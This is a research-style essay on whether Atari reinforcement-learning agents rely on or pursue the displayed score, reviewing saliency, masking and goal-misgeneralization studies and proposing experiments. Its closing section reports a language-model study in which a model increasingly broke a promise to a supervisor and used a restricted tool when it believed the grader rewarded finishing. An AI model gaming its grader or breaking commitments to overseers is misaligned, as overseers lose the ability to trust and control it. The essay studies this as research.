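The digits influenced the agent's moves, which is surprising if they are only useful for estimating value. One possible reason is that the policy and value outputs share their early layers, so digits that help estimate value can also affect the policy by accident.

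Changing the displayed score could change which action a Q-network chooses, even if it shifts the Q-values only slightly. In Wang and colleagues' Seaquest network, the Q-values of the best two actions differed by only about 0.04 on average. If a change in the digits raised the second-best action's Q-value by 0.05 more than the best action's, the agent would often choose a different move.

Changing the displayed score could have a very small effect on each move and still reduce the agent's total reward. If it changed one move in 100, the agent would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a changed move. Amidar's enemies move in fixed loops, so even one detour can bring the agent to later junctions at an unfamiliar time. A lower total therefore shows that the digits affected some moves but is a poor measure of how strongly the network relies on them.

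### What the three hypotheses predict

The Amidar experiment does not test the three hypotheses about value, because Atrey and colleagues did not report the agent's value estimates under the four changes. An experimenter could test them directly, without having the agent play, by changing only the digits in frame stacks from ordinary games and comparing the network's outputs before and after. A dueling network is especially suitable because its value stream has a separate output.

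Three changes to the displayed score would be useful tests. *Frozen* digits keep showing an old total while the agent earns points. An *unearned rise* adds points to the display without any reward and leaves them there. *Copied* digits come from another moment in the same game and are identical in all four stacked frames. The table shows the predictions of each hypothesis and of the idea that the agent has memorized a route.

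| Use of the digits | V with frozen digits | V after an unearned rise | V with copied digits | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward cue | Lacks its usual response to new points | Changes for three stacks, then returns | Stays the same if the score was already steady | Usually the same |
| Progress clock | Stays typical of the frozen score | Moves to what is typical of the new score | Moves towards what is typical of the copied score | Usually the same |
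| State feature | Misses the approach of a limit | Changes if the new score is near a limit | Changes if either score is near a limit | Usually the same |
| Memorized route | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | The move that belongs to the displayed score |

The prediction in the reward cue row is based on the assumption that the network responds to a change in the digits. If a high total itself raised V, V would stay higher for as long as the displayed score did.

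Suppose a strong Pong agent has 11 points and has just won a rally. Under the earlier assumptions, the value of this state is 1.21. If the experimenter changes the displayed score to 12, the correct value for the new score is less than 0.01 lower, so a network that uses the score as a state feature should hardly change its estimate, while one that uses it as a reward cue should change its estimate briefly. If the display changes to 20 instead, the state-feature network should lower its estimate to about 0.55 and keep it low.

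A network that used the score to judge how much time is left would also lower its estimate at 20 points, because that score usually appears near the end of a game. Painting new digits in Pong therefore cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. Freeway is a better test because none of its known rules depend on the score. In the simplified version, an agent with 10 points has 1,400 steps left and a value of 1.21. If changing the displayed score to 32 lowers the estimate to 0.55, the network is using the score to judge how much time is left.

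The experimenter could also change the score in the game's memory and let the agent play on. The lower estimate would then be correct in Pong, where a player whose score is set to 20 needs only one more point, but wrong in Freeway, where the agent would still have 1,400 steps left.

Because reward is the change in score, editing the agent's score in memory from 11 to 20 could register as 9 points of reward. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define reward the same way in their version of Amidar. The false reward would not affect a trained network's moves, but the experimenter would have to subtract it from the total. Atrey and colleagues do not explain how they handled this.

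An experimenter who changes the displayed score should also make an equally large change to a part of the screen that carries no information, and compare the effects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested DQN and several other algorithms on altered Atari games. Most of the changes, such as new colours or stationary cars in Freeway, should have made the games easier or left them about as hard. The agents' performance still dropped sharply on most of the altered games. The study also had 128 people play 15 of the games, and they improved on 13 of the altered versions. If a Q-network plays worse after a change to its score, the cause may be this general fragility.

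### Related tests on Q-networks

Three of the claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey came with further experiments, and two of those concern Q-networks. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2019), Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their agent had memorized positions in Ms. Pac-Man, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent repeated its earlier moves and did not collect the pellet. In Space Invaders, the agent usually fired from the far left, which worked well against a triangular group of ships. When they inverted the triangle, it still fired from there and failed to clear the ships. These results suggest that a Q-network can repeat a learned routine after the situation changes, but they do not show whether it uses the score to track how far through the routine it is.

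Witty and colleagues ran an experiment more like the Amidar one. They trained a dueling network on an editable version of the game, then changed the board, the enemies or the player's starting position, but not the score. When they covered one to four segments before play began, or moved the starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering a segment. The altered games were not much harder in themselves, since agents trained on them from the start earned 77% and 90% of the usual reward.

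This is some evidence against a Q-network choosing its moves from the score alone. The changes came before the game began, so the display probably still read 0, and an agent that relied only on the score would have made its usual first moves. This agent evidently also relied on the picture of the board. It could still have used the score in combination with the board, and an unfamiliar combination might have contributed to the failure.

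Witty and colleagues also measured the error in the network's value estimates:

error = estimated value − value actually obtained.

The network's value estimates had small errors, roughly balanced around zero, in the ordinary game, but were consistently too high in the altered games. Such overestimates can appear even if the changes don't raise the estimates. If the estimate stays at 5 while the agent plays so badly that the true value falls from 5 to 1, the error is 4. To test the effect of the displayed score, an experimenter would therefore need to compare the network's estimates for frames that differ only in the score digits, as well as measure the reward that follows.

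More varied training made the agent less fragile. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent scored almost twice as many points in the altered games. Random starts might also make an agent less sensitive to changes in the displayed score, because they make it harder to connect each score with one point on a fixed route. Comparing agents trained with and without random starts could test this.

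### Tools for a direct test

In 2019, Tosch and colleagues wrote that the standard emulator did not let experiments resume play from an arbitrary modified state. Later tools have removed much of this obstacle. Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, which alters the original games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and they used some of these to test trained Q-networks. The variations they list for Amidar change how the enemies or the player look, or give the player unlimited lives, but none changes the score.

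A newer tool, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), makes such changes simpler. It contains rewritten versions of more than 45 Atari games, whose rules and state researchers can edit directly. The state includes variables such as the players' scores, and a modification can change or hide a variable after each step. The software can then draw ordinary frames for a convolutional network. The games include Pong, Freeway, Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, so an experimenter could test the predictions under different rules.

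Delfosse and colleagues used PPO in their own experiments and measured changes in total reward. They did not train Q-networks or report value estimates. An experimenter would probably have to train a new Q-network, because Delfosse and colleagues warn that small differences between the simulators prevent agents trained on the original games from transferring directly. Training should not take long, since their PPO agents trained from pixels for 100 million steps in less than an hour on a single graphics processor, although a Q-network might take longer.

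## What happens when an agent is trained without seeing the score?

Hiding the score throughout training can lower or raise an agent's reward. In Breakout and Seaquest, actor-critic agents that trained without seeing the score earned much less reward than agents that saw it. In Sonic the Hedgehog, hiding the scoreboard helped agents on levels they had not trained on. Q-networks have learned to play Pong, Enduro and Breakout well without seeing the score, but those experiments included no matching networks that could see it, so they don't show how hiding it affected the networks' play.

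Hiding the score from the start of training tests whether an agent needs it, while altering the score after training tests whether the agent relies on it. When Atrey and colleagues scrambled the score in Amidar, their agent had already learned to use the digits and had no chance to adjust. An agent that never sees the digits can learn to get similar information elsewhere. In Amidar, the score rises as the player covers the track, so the covered track provides much of the same information. An agent that relies heavily on the digits could therefore have played just as well if it had trained without them.

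Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the score digits hurt a DQN's play on Breakout's second wall, so they proposed training one without the score. The closest studies either use another algorithm or have no agent that sees the score. DeepMind's change from cropped frames in 2013 to whole frames in 2015 doesn't isolate the score's effect either, because the 2015 version also added a second copy of the network to calculate the targets.

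### Comparisons with and without the score

Two studies compared agents that saw the score with similar agents that did not. Michaud and colleagues trained PPO agents on the emulator's true reward for 10 million steps, as a baseline for their learned reward models. Song and colleagues covered Sonic's scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and measured the reward on new levels. They did this with both their network designs, the DQN-like NatureCNN and IMPALA.

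| Game and agent | Reward with score visible | Reward with score hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, PPO | 360.3 | 258.5 | -28% |
| Seaquest, PPO | 1,746 | 934 | -47% |
| Sonic, NatureCNN, new levels | 1,052 | 1,141 | +8% |
| Sonic, IMPALA, new levels | 1,130 | 1,250 | +11% |

The losses in the Atari games are large, but, as with the learned rewards, Michaud and colleagues give a single figure for each condition and no spread. A study by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, gives an idea of how much such figures can vary. Its PPO agents were also trained on Breakout for 10 million steps with ordinary greyscale frames, and they averaged about 290 points over three runs (95% confidence interval 259 to 307). That is 70 points below Michaud and colleagues' agent with the score visible, or more than two-thirds of the 102-point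 gap between their visible and hidden conditions. The set-ups differed in other ways, so not all of the 70 points is chance, but small differences between experiments can evidently matter almost as much as the score did.

The loss in Breakout is also hard to explain. Until the player clears the first wall, the displayed score equals the total value of the missing bricks, so a network could in principle work it out from the wall alone. Average scores of 360 and 259 suggest that many games ended before the player cleared that wall. If the loss is real, the digits probably helped because they were easier to use than the bricks, not because they contained extra information.

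In Seaquest, the picture has no such record of the enemies already destroyed. In a 2025 study of confounding, Li and colleagues note that a score can show how difficult the game has become or even which level the player is on. This might explain why the loss was larger in Seaquest. However, the loss was smaller in Seaquest when Michaud and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards, so the difference between the two games may mean little.

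Hiding the score could also slow a PPO agent's learning even if the agent doesn't need the score to choose its moves. PPO uses its value estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, so worse estimates make its policy updates noisier. A DQN has no separate policy. Its value estimates do affect its training targets, but it chooses actions by comparing Q-values, and an error shared by all of them doesn't change the comparison. The reward that PPO agents lose when the score is hidden is therefore a poor guide to how much a DQN would lose.

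The Sonic result is firmer. Gains appeared with both designs, and at 89 and 120 they are about two and three times the standard deviation of 40 that Song and colleagues report between runs. But the black rectangle also covered the timer, which may have hurt the agent more than the score did.

### Q-networks that never saw the score

Some Q-networks have reached high scores without seeing the score. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the score with a black background and trained dueling networks for 50 million steps on rewards learned from comparisons between clips. Without expert demonstrations, the networks averaged 19 in Pong (close to the maximum of 21), 1,600 in Enduro, and 100 in Breakout.

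The Enduro result is especially relevant because Wang and colleagues' value map for a dueling network highlighted the score in that game. An expert game tester, whose existing recordings Ibarz and colleagues used in their other experiments, averaged only 641, so a dueling network can evidently play Enduro very well with the score hidden. Ibarz and colleagues do not specify whether their mask also covered the countdown of cars left to pass.

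They also list results for the same algorithm trained with demonstrations and the true reward:

| Game | Learned reward, score hidden | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues warn that this table "does not compare like with like", because the agents with a learned reward had feedback on less than 1% of their experience, so it is not a test of the score. The huge gap in Seaquest arose because those agents never learned to come up for air. They did not receive the signal that marks the end of a game, and the small penalty that replaced it was smaller than what they gained by staying down to shoot enemies.

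Christiano and colleagues trained baseline A2C agents on the true reward, apparently with the score hidden, since they usually masked it and mention no exception for this baseline. They ran the baseline three times for each game, but did not train one with the score visible. It did badly in Enduro, for example, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning to pass cars by making random moves. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether hiding the score also contributed.

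Li and colleagues report the broadest results for Q-networks. They trained plain DQNs on twelve Atari games with parts of the screen masked, so that the agents would not depend on information that people rarely use much when they play. In six of the games, the mask covered only the score and the number of lives. Each DQN played for 1 million steps, and the averages below are from five runs.

| Game | Random play | Plain DQN | Causal DQN | Demonstrator |
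|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 5.8 | 44.0 | 282.6 | 232.4 |
| Asterix | 210 | 650 | 2,587 | 3,081 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 2.2 | 131.2 | 219.2 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 259 | 12,416 | 44,196 | 35,400 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 1,192 | 1,748 | 2,317 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 237 | 980 | 1,412 |

The plain DQN made some progress in Ms. Pac-Man and Kung-Fu Master but almost none in Breakout. Li and colleagues conclude that hiding these features makes learning much harder for a DQN. However, they did not train a plain DQN on the whole screen for comparison, and they trained for only a million steps. They report that the plain DQN's results usually begin to improve only after about 3 million steps, so a DQN that could see the score might have done just as badly in the first million.

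In Pong, Li and colleagues' plain DQN averaged -20.8, about the same as random play. The missing score is unlikely to be the main reason, since Ibarz and colleagues' dueling network reached 19 without it. The plain DQN trained for a fiftieth as long, and its mask also hid the opponent's paddle.

The causal DQN in the table learned from a demonstrator, an actor-critic agent that saw the whole screen. For the action that the demonstrator took, it used the ordinary DQN target. For every other action, it assumed the worst:

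y = r_min + γ min max Q(s′, a′),

where r_min is the lowest possible reward, the maximum runs over the actions a′, and the minimum runs over a random sample of possible next states s′. This lowers the Q-values of the moves that the demonstrator did not choose, and so encourages the network to copy the demonstrator.

The causal DQN averaged 21.0 in Pong, the best possible result. With a stronger demonstrator, it averaged 408 in Breakout, close to the 432 points that the first wall is worth. A convolutional Q-network can therefore learn to choose good moves in these games without seeing the score. The experiment can't show whether the score would have improved the network's value estimates, because the algorithm is designed to make those estimates too low.

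The causal DQN outscored the first demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on irrelevant features of the picture, which would imply that hiding the score can help. But the stronger demonstrator outscored the causal DQN in all six games where the mask covered only the score and lives. In Amidar, it averaged 2,148 to the causal DQN's 463, so the first demonstrator's weakness there probably had little to do with the score.

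### Masks that may also remove the score

Other researchers have hidden most of the screen for different reasons, and some of their masks may have removed the score too. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained a network to find the parts of the screen that best predict a human player's next move. They used its maps to filter the input of dueling networks in six games, keeping about 16% of the image features on average. The filtered agents did about as well as agents with the full input, averaging 1.10 on a scale where random play is 0 and the full input is 1. With three runs per game, that gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

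Krauss and Yairi removed score indicators from the recorded play they used to make the maps, but they do not say whether they also removed them from the games the dueling networks played. If they did, neither group of agents saw the score, so the comparison does not test the effect of hiding it. If they did not, the filter may have removed the score along with most of the scene. The filtered agents did worst in Enduro, at 0.79, and Seaquest, at 0.86, which both have informative status displays. Losing information from those displays could explain this, but the filters hid so much else that the evidence is weak.

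The object masks that Blüml and colleagues tested are a little more informative. The masks kept the objects in each frame, which were found with the OCAtari library, and blacked out the background. It is unclear from their description whether score digits counted as objects. In the binary masks, however, every object becomes a solid white rectangle, so the agent would have seen either white blocks in place of the digits or nothing at all. Either way, it could not have told a 3 from an 8, although it might have seen how many digits the score had.

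These agents, which trained with PPO, did about as well as agents with ordinary frames, and sometimes better:

| Game | Ordinary frames | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 565 (540–575) | 520 (413–618) |
| Breakout | 290 (259–307) | 360 (332–373) |
| Freeway | 31.8 (30–32) | 33.0 (33–33) |
| Pong | 21 (21–21) | 21 (21–21) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In Breakout, the agents with binary masks gained 24%, whereas Michaud and colleagues' PPO agent lost 28% without the score. The masks also simplified the rest of the picture, which may have helped more than losing the score hurt. Still, the result casts doubt on whether a PPO agent needs readable digits to play Breakout well. Scrambling the score made Atrey and colleagues' trained Amidar agent play worse, but the Amidar result above suggests that an agent trained without legible digits may do almost as well as one trained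 with them.

### Why hiding the score can help or hurt

The Atari and Sonic results are compatible because the agents were tested under different conditions. Michaud and colleagues tested agents on the game they had trained on, where any regular link between the score and later events still held. Song and colleagues tested agents on new levels, where a link learned on the old levels could mislead them. The same display could raise an agent's reward by 100 on familiar levels and lower it by 100 on new ones. An Atari DQN normally trains and plays on one game, as in Michaud and colleagues' tests. Breakout's second wall is more like a new level, because the agent may rarely reach it in training.

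Measuring only total reward can also hide the effect that the saliency maps suggest. In the earlier example of a strong Pong agent, a network that could not see the score would estimate a value of about 2.1 at all 21 winning shots, although the true value at the last one is 1. Its root-mean-square error would be about 0.29, with two-thirds of the squared error coming from the last shot. The agent would still win 21–0, so someone who looked only at its reward would conclude that seeing the score made no difference.

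Conversely, an agent might estimate value almost as well without the score but score fewer points because a slight change early in training led it to a worse strategy. Ibarz and colleagues found that Breakout scores depended heavily on whether the agent discovered how to tunnel behind the wall. If two of three runs learn to tunnel with the score visible and only one of three does with it hidden, the average scores will differ a lot, even though the digits may not have caused the difference.

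### A clean test

The easiest test would compare how well networks predict reward, without training them to play. An experimenter could record many games by one trained agent and use them to train two sets of networks to predict the discounted clipped reward that followed each frame stack. The score would be visible to one set and hidden from the other. Because all the networks would learn from the same games, differences in strategy could not affect the result, and a difference in accuracy on new recordings would show how much useful information the networks could get from the digits.

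This would show whether the score helps to predict value, but not how it affects a network that learns by playing. For that, the experimenter would train dueling networks from scratch on the true reward, with several versions of the screen:

| Version of the screen | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | Provides the comparison |
| Black rectangle over the score | Removes the digits |
| Equal rectangle over an empty area | Checks whether a rectangle matters in itself |
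| Digits from the same moment of another game | Keeps the look of a score and a rough sign of the time, but not the agent's own total |
| Step counter in place of the score | Shows the time without the score |

The comparison between the two rectangles is essential because the choice of which area to hide can matter more than its size, as Krauss and Yairi's controls show. One control mask kept the parts of the screen where people were likely to look. It let through the same share of features as their main mask, but its agents averaged only 0.52. The reverse of their main mask kept 84% of the features, and its agents scored 0.68.

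Each rectangle should stay in the same place and cover the digits before the software shrinks the frame. Krauss and Yairi point out that their network saw the whole picture before it chose which parts to keep, so its choice could reflect what the mask then hid. A fixed rectangle avoids this problem. It should leave the lives, oxygen gauge and clock visible. It should also be identical in training and testing, because a slightly misaligned mask badly affected Ibarz and colleagues' agents.

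The borrowed digits and the step counter would help separate the hypotheses. In Freeway, digits from another game played by an equally skilled agent would still show roughly how much time had passed. If the score is only a progress clock, these digits and the step counter should both work almost as well as the real digits. In Pong, the borrowed digits would need to include both players' scores. They would often be wrong about how many points were left, and a step counter would give only a rough idea. If the score is a state feature there, only the real digits should make the estimates accurate near the end.

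In Enduro, the experimenter would have to hide the odometer and the countdown separately, because covering the whole dashboard at once would not show which of them the network had used.

To measure the accuracy of a network's estimates, the experimenter could let it play new games and compare its highest Q-value in each state with the reward it then earned:

error = max Q(s, a) − (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

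The highest Q-value is a better choice than the value stream's output, which is closer to an average over the actions. Q-networks tend to overestimate, because the target uses the maximum over the actions, which is often an estimate that happens to be too high. Li et al. and Ibarz et al. both used double Q-learning, which reduces this problem by choosing the best next action with one copy of the network and estimating its value with another. The experimenter should use double Q-learning for every version of the screen, and report the errors separately for the start and end of a game, because in Pong an average over the whole game would hide most of the effect.

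Repeating the experiment with a discount factor of 0.999 would provide another check. If the score matters because it shows how close the game is to ending, hiding it should make value estimates worse over a much longer part of the game.

The test would also need many more runs than the existing studies used. Suppose the rewards from identical training runs have a standard deviation of 15% of their average. The experimenter would then need about 36 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10% at the usual significance level. For the same chance of detection with five runs of each, the true difference would have to be about 30%, and with three runs about 45%. The experiment with recorded games would probably need fewer runs, because all the networks would have the same training data.

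Testing Zahavy and colleagues' conjecture about Breakout takes one more step after training. The experimenter could start some games on a full first wall, with the display at 0, and others on a full second wall, with the display at 432. The two walls look the same to a network that can't see the score, so it should play them equally well. If a network that sees the score does clearly worse on the second wall, the digits are the likely cause. Starting games on the second wall would also avoid the problem that agents seldom reach it.

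## Does attention to the score mean that the agent pursues the score?

Attention to the score does not mean that the agent pursues it. Saliency maps show that some networks' value estimates depend on the score digits, and the Amidar experiment shows that one agent's moves also depended on them. But an agent that pursued the score would have to choose moves because they raise the displayed score. Nobody seems to have tested an Atari agent for this, and the way a Q-network trains suggests that any such tendency would fade with more training.

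An agent can attend to the score without pursuing it. Near the end of a game of Pong, a strong agent's value estimate should depend on the score digits, but its choice of action need not. An agent that has memorized a route through Amidar might turn left whenever the display reads 57. Its choice depends on the digits, but it isn't trying to raise them, just as a driver who leaves the motorway when the odometer reads 57 miles isn't trying to raise the reading.

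A high score doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing the displayed score either. In ordinary play, the moves that earn reward also raise the display, so an agent that pursued the displayed score could play just like one that didn't.

### The same amount added to every action

If the digits add the same amount to every Q-value, the ranking of the actions doesn't change, so the agent makes the same choice. Wang and colleagues note that a dueling network needs only its advantage stream to choose actions. In Enduro, the saliency map that highlights the score belongs to the value stream, which the trained agent therefore doesn't need for driving.

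A Q-network doesn't predict the next screen before it acts, so any preference for moves that raise the displayed score must already be in its weights.

### How value can shape behaviour during training

Training can put such a preference there, because the value of the next state is part of the target. Suppose the network's estimate is

V(s) = U(s) + β × D(s),

where U is the correct value, D is the displayed score, and β is an error for each point on the display. The best Q-value in the next state contains the same error. If an action raises the display by Δ, its target is

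y = r + γ(U(s′) + β(D + Δ)).

If one action raises the displayed score by Δ and an equally good action leaves it unchanged, their targets differ by γβΔ. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, a rise of 20 points adds about 0.2 to the target. That is about five times the typical gap between the two best actions in Wang and colleagues' Seaquest network, so it could easily change which action the agent prefers. Actor-critic agents have a similar weakness because they make an action more likely when the reward plus the value of the next state is higher than expected.

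The error does not last if the agent keeps training on states like these. The target for a state contains γ times the error in the next state. Suppose that the agent's way of playing stays the same and that each round of training moves every estimate all the way to its target. After k rounds, the error is

γᵏ × β × (displayed score k steps later),

or zero if the game has ended by then. If the display reads 400 and rises by an average of one point per step, the error starts at 4.0. It is about 1.8 after 100 rounds and 0.06 after 500. Real training is less tidy, because the network moves only part of the way to each target and a change for one screen affects others, but the pressure is in the same direction.

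Training removes only the part of the network's response to the score that is wrong. If the score helps to predict future reward, the correct value depends on it and the network should keep using it, but this isn't the same as pursuing the score. The strong Pong agent's value just after a point falls from 0.85 at 19 points to 0.55 at 20, so an agent that only sought screens with high values would avoid its twentieth point. With 19 points, however, the reward for winning the rally outweighs this drop, since the target is 1 + 0.99 × 0.55 ≈ 1.54 for winning and about -0.16 for losing.

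### When training would not correct the error

In ordinary play, the digits almost never rise without a reward, so training hardly limits how the network responds to a rise that earns nothing. A response that is useful in the normal game could then produce a wrong estimate. For example, if points come in runs, the network should raise its estimate of future reward after a recent rise in the score, and it would probably do the same if the digits rose without a reward.

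*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that it can be hard to predict which cue an agent will follow when two cues always appear together in training. PPO agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, where the reward fitted colour and shape equally well. When the researchers then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, the agents usually went for the gem, so they had learned to follow colour more than shape.

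Even in ordinary games, reward clipping makes changes in the displayed score differ slightly from the training reward. In Pacman, a network with a large positive β should favor the bonus box, which adds far more to the displayed score than a brick does for the same training reward. Zahavy and colleagues' DQN gave low values to screens with the box, which is weak evidence against a large positive β in that game, although the network may have had too little practice at reaching the box.

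### A button that raises only the digits

A direct test would give the agent a way to raise the displayed score without earning reward. Freeway is a good game for this because its known rules don't depend on the score. If the network has an output for every joystick action, it already has a Q-value for the fire button, which the player doesn't need. After training, the experimenter could make that button add 1 to the displayed score, with no reward and no other effect on the game.

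At first, the experimenter should keep the weights fixed. The agent can't learn what the button does during this stage, so how often it presses the button means little. The experimenter should instead press the button for the agent and measure how much V changes.

Training should then resume with the button still available. The agent will sometimes press it while exploring, and the target will pass the change in V back to the Q-value of pressing. In the simplified Freeway, the value just after a crossing is 1.21, and a press wastes one step, which lowers the return by about 0.012. If the higher display raises V by 0.02, the target for pressing is 0.99 × 1.23 ≈ 1.218, so pressing looks slightly better than walking.

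| Change in V after a press | Early in the new training | Much later |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by more than 0.012 | The agent presses more often | Presses become rare |
| Stays about the same | The agent learns that pressing wastes a step | Presses are rare |
| Falls | The agent avoids the button more strongly | Presses are rare |

The early increase would correct itself, because each press of the button would give the agent another record of a raised score with no extra reward, lowering the value it assigns to raised scores. Even a little of this experience may have a large effect. In CoinRun, a platform game in which a coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, agents learned to run right and ignore the coin when it was elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the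 problem.

Whether the early increase in button presses counts as pursuit depends partly on how "pursuit" is defined. The agent would be pressing the button because of how the digits change its value estimate, but it would stop once the estimate was correct. The training target could not explain any pressing that continued after that.

The test needs at least two controls. One is a button that changes an equally large patch elsewhere on the screen, in case any new change attracts the agent. The other is a button that gives a reward without changing the display, to check that the network can learn to use a new button at all.

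The result should be different for an agent trained on a learned reward model that relies on the score display. The Seaquest reward model that Michaud and colleagues examined seems to output a reward when the digits change. With such a model, a button that changed the digits would earn the agent a reward at every press, and further training would strengthen the habit of pressing it.

A reward can depend on the displayed score without making the agent pursue it. Michaud and colleagues cite a known result that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Here Φ can be any function of the state, including β times the displayed score. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains 19.8β when the score goes from 0 to 20, then loses 0.2β on every later step while the display stays at 20. If the game never ends, the discounted losses add up to 19.8β and cancel the gain. The Seaquest model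 has no such offsetting loss, so an agent could gain reward by raising the digits.

### The nearest experiments

The closest published result may be in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes agents that earned reward for opening chests in a maze game. Each chest used up a key. The agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key. The screen showed collected keys in the top right corner, and an agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the displayed keys too.

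That agent was pursuing part of a status display, probably because the pictures looked like keys it could pick up. It wasn't trying to raise a count. Score digits don't look like anything an Atari agent can collect.

The CoinRun agents provide better evidence on whether a value map reveals what an agent pursues. When researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent walked straight through it in all 114 cases, although the network's value output was highest just before the wall. Earlier results had suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall, because the value output was highest at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and gradient maps highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin.

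These were PPO agents. A DQN chooses actions by their Q-values, so its choices can't conflict with its value estimates in quite the same way. However, it compares actions on one screen, not the values of successive screens, and its estimates may be inconsistent on unfamiliar screens, so it too could move away from the screen it values most.

### Do trained agents seek reward itself?

The question about the digits resembles a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward for its own sake. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that it generally doesn't. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can't have both.

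In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the AI's tendency to recognize trash and put it away. The AI may later learn what the button does, but it has no particular reason to press the button because training has never strengthened plans to do so.

Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods such as PPO. DQN is not one of these methods. The essay also discusses value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of values and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. With enough updates, a large reward anywhere will draw the agent towards it. DQN's target passes value back in the same way, but only along steps that the agent has recorded, so a DQN agent that had never pressed the display button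 would have learned nothing about the button's effect.

Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour systems that choose actions this way. In his view, limited exploration would not prevent this unless reward matched task completion perfectly. Steve Byrnes took a position in between. He thought an agent whose early rewards always came with completed tasks might come to want the task, the reward or both, so he would say only that it won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

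Neither side's argument gives much reason to expect an Atari agent to pursue the digits. Christiano's argument depends on reward-seeking earning more reward, but pursuing the digits earns no more than pursuing the events that score points. His argument also assumes an understanding of the world that a DQN lacks. Because the digits are not the reward, an agent that raised them without earning reward would not be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. It would be closer to the agent Turner expects, which pursues something that accompanied reward in training.

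*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post based on a toy mathematical model, proposes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more diverse. A DQN usually trains on only one game.

### What a language model has that an Atari network lacks

The best recent evidence for reward-seeking comes from language models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores its answers. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and the users preferred another, and in the other set the preferences were swapped. The measure was

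grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the users prefer it.

The model must learn that the grader and users like different things. If it learned only what the grader liked, it might assume that users liked it too, and its behaviour would then fit an attempt to please either one.

In some tests, OpenAI's leadership took the place of the users and the choice was between honesty and finishing a task. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, gives results for two stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training:

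| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. This may not be true of every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model, did not find the effect. The o3 result also does not refute Turner's claim, which is about agents that value reward mainly for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader as a means to some other end.

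The same test would not work on an Atari Q-network. The network can't read documents, its input contains nothing about a grader, and there is no second party whose wishes could conflict with the reward. An experimenter can only separate the displayed score from the reward, as the button does. This is easier than testing a language model in one respect, because a DQN can't recognize a test and the experimenter can just change the game. Højmark and colleagues had to instil the beliefs through training, partly because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in its prompt as a test.
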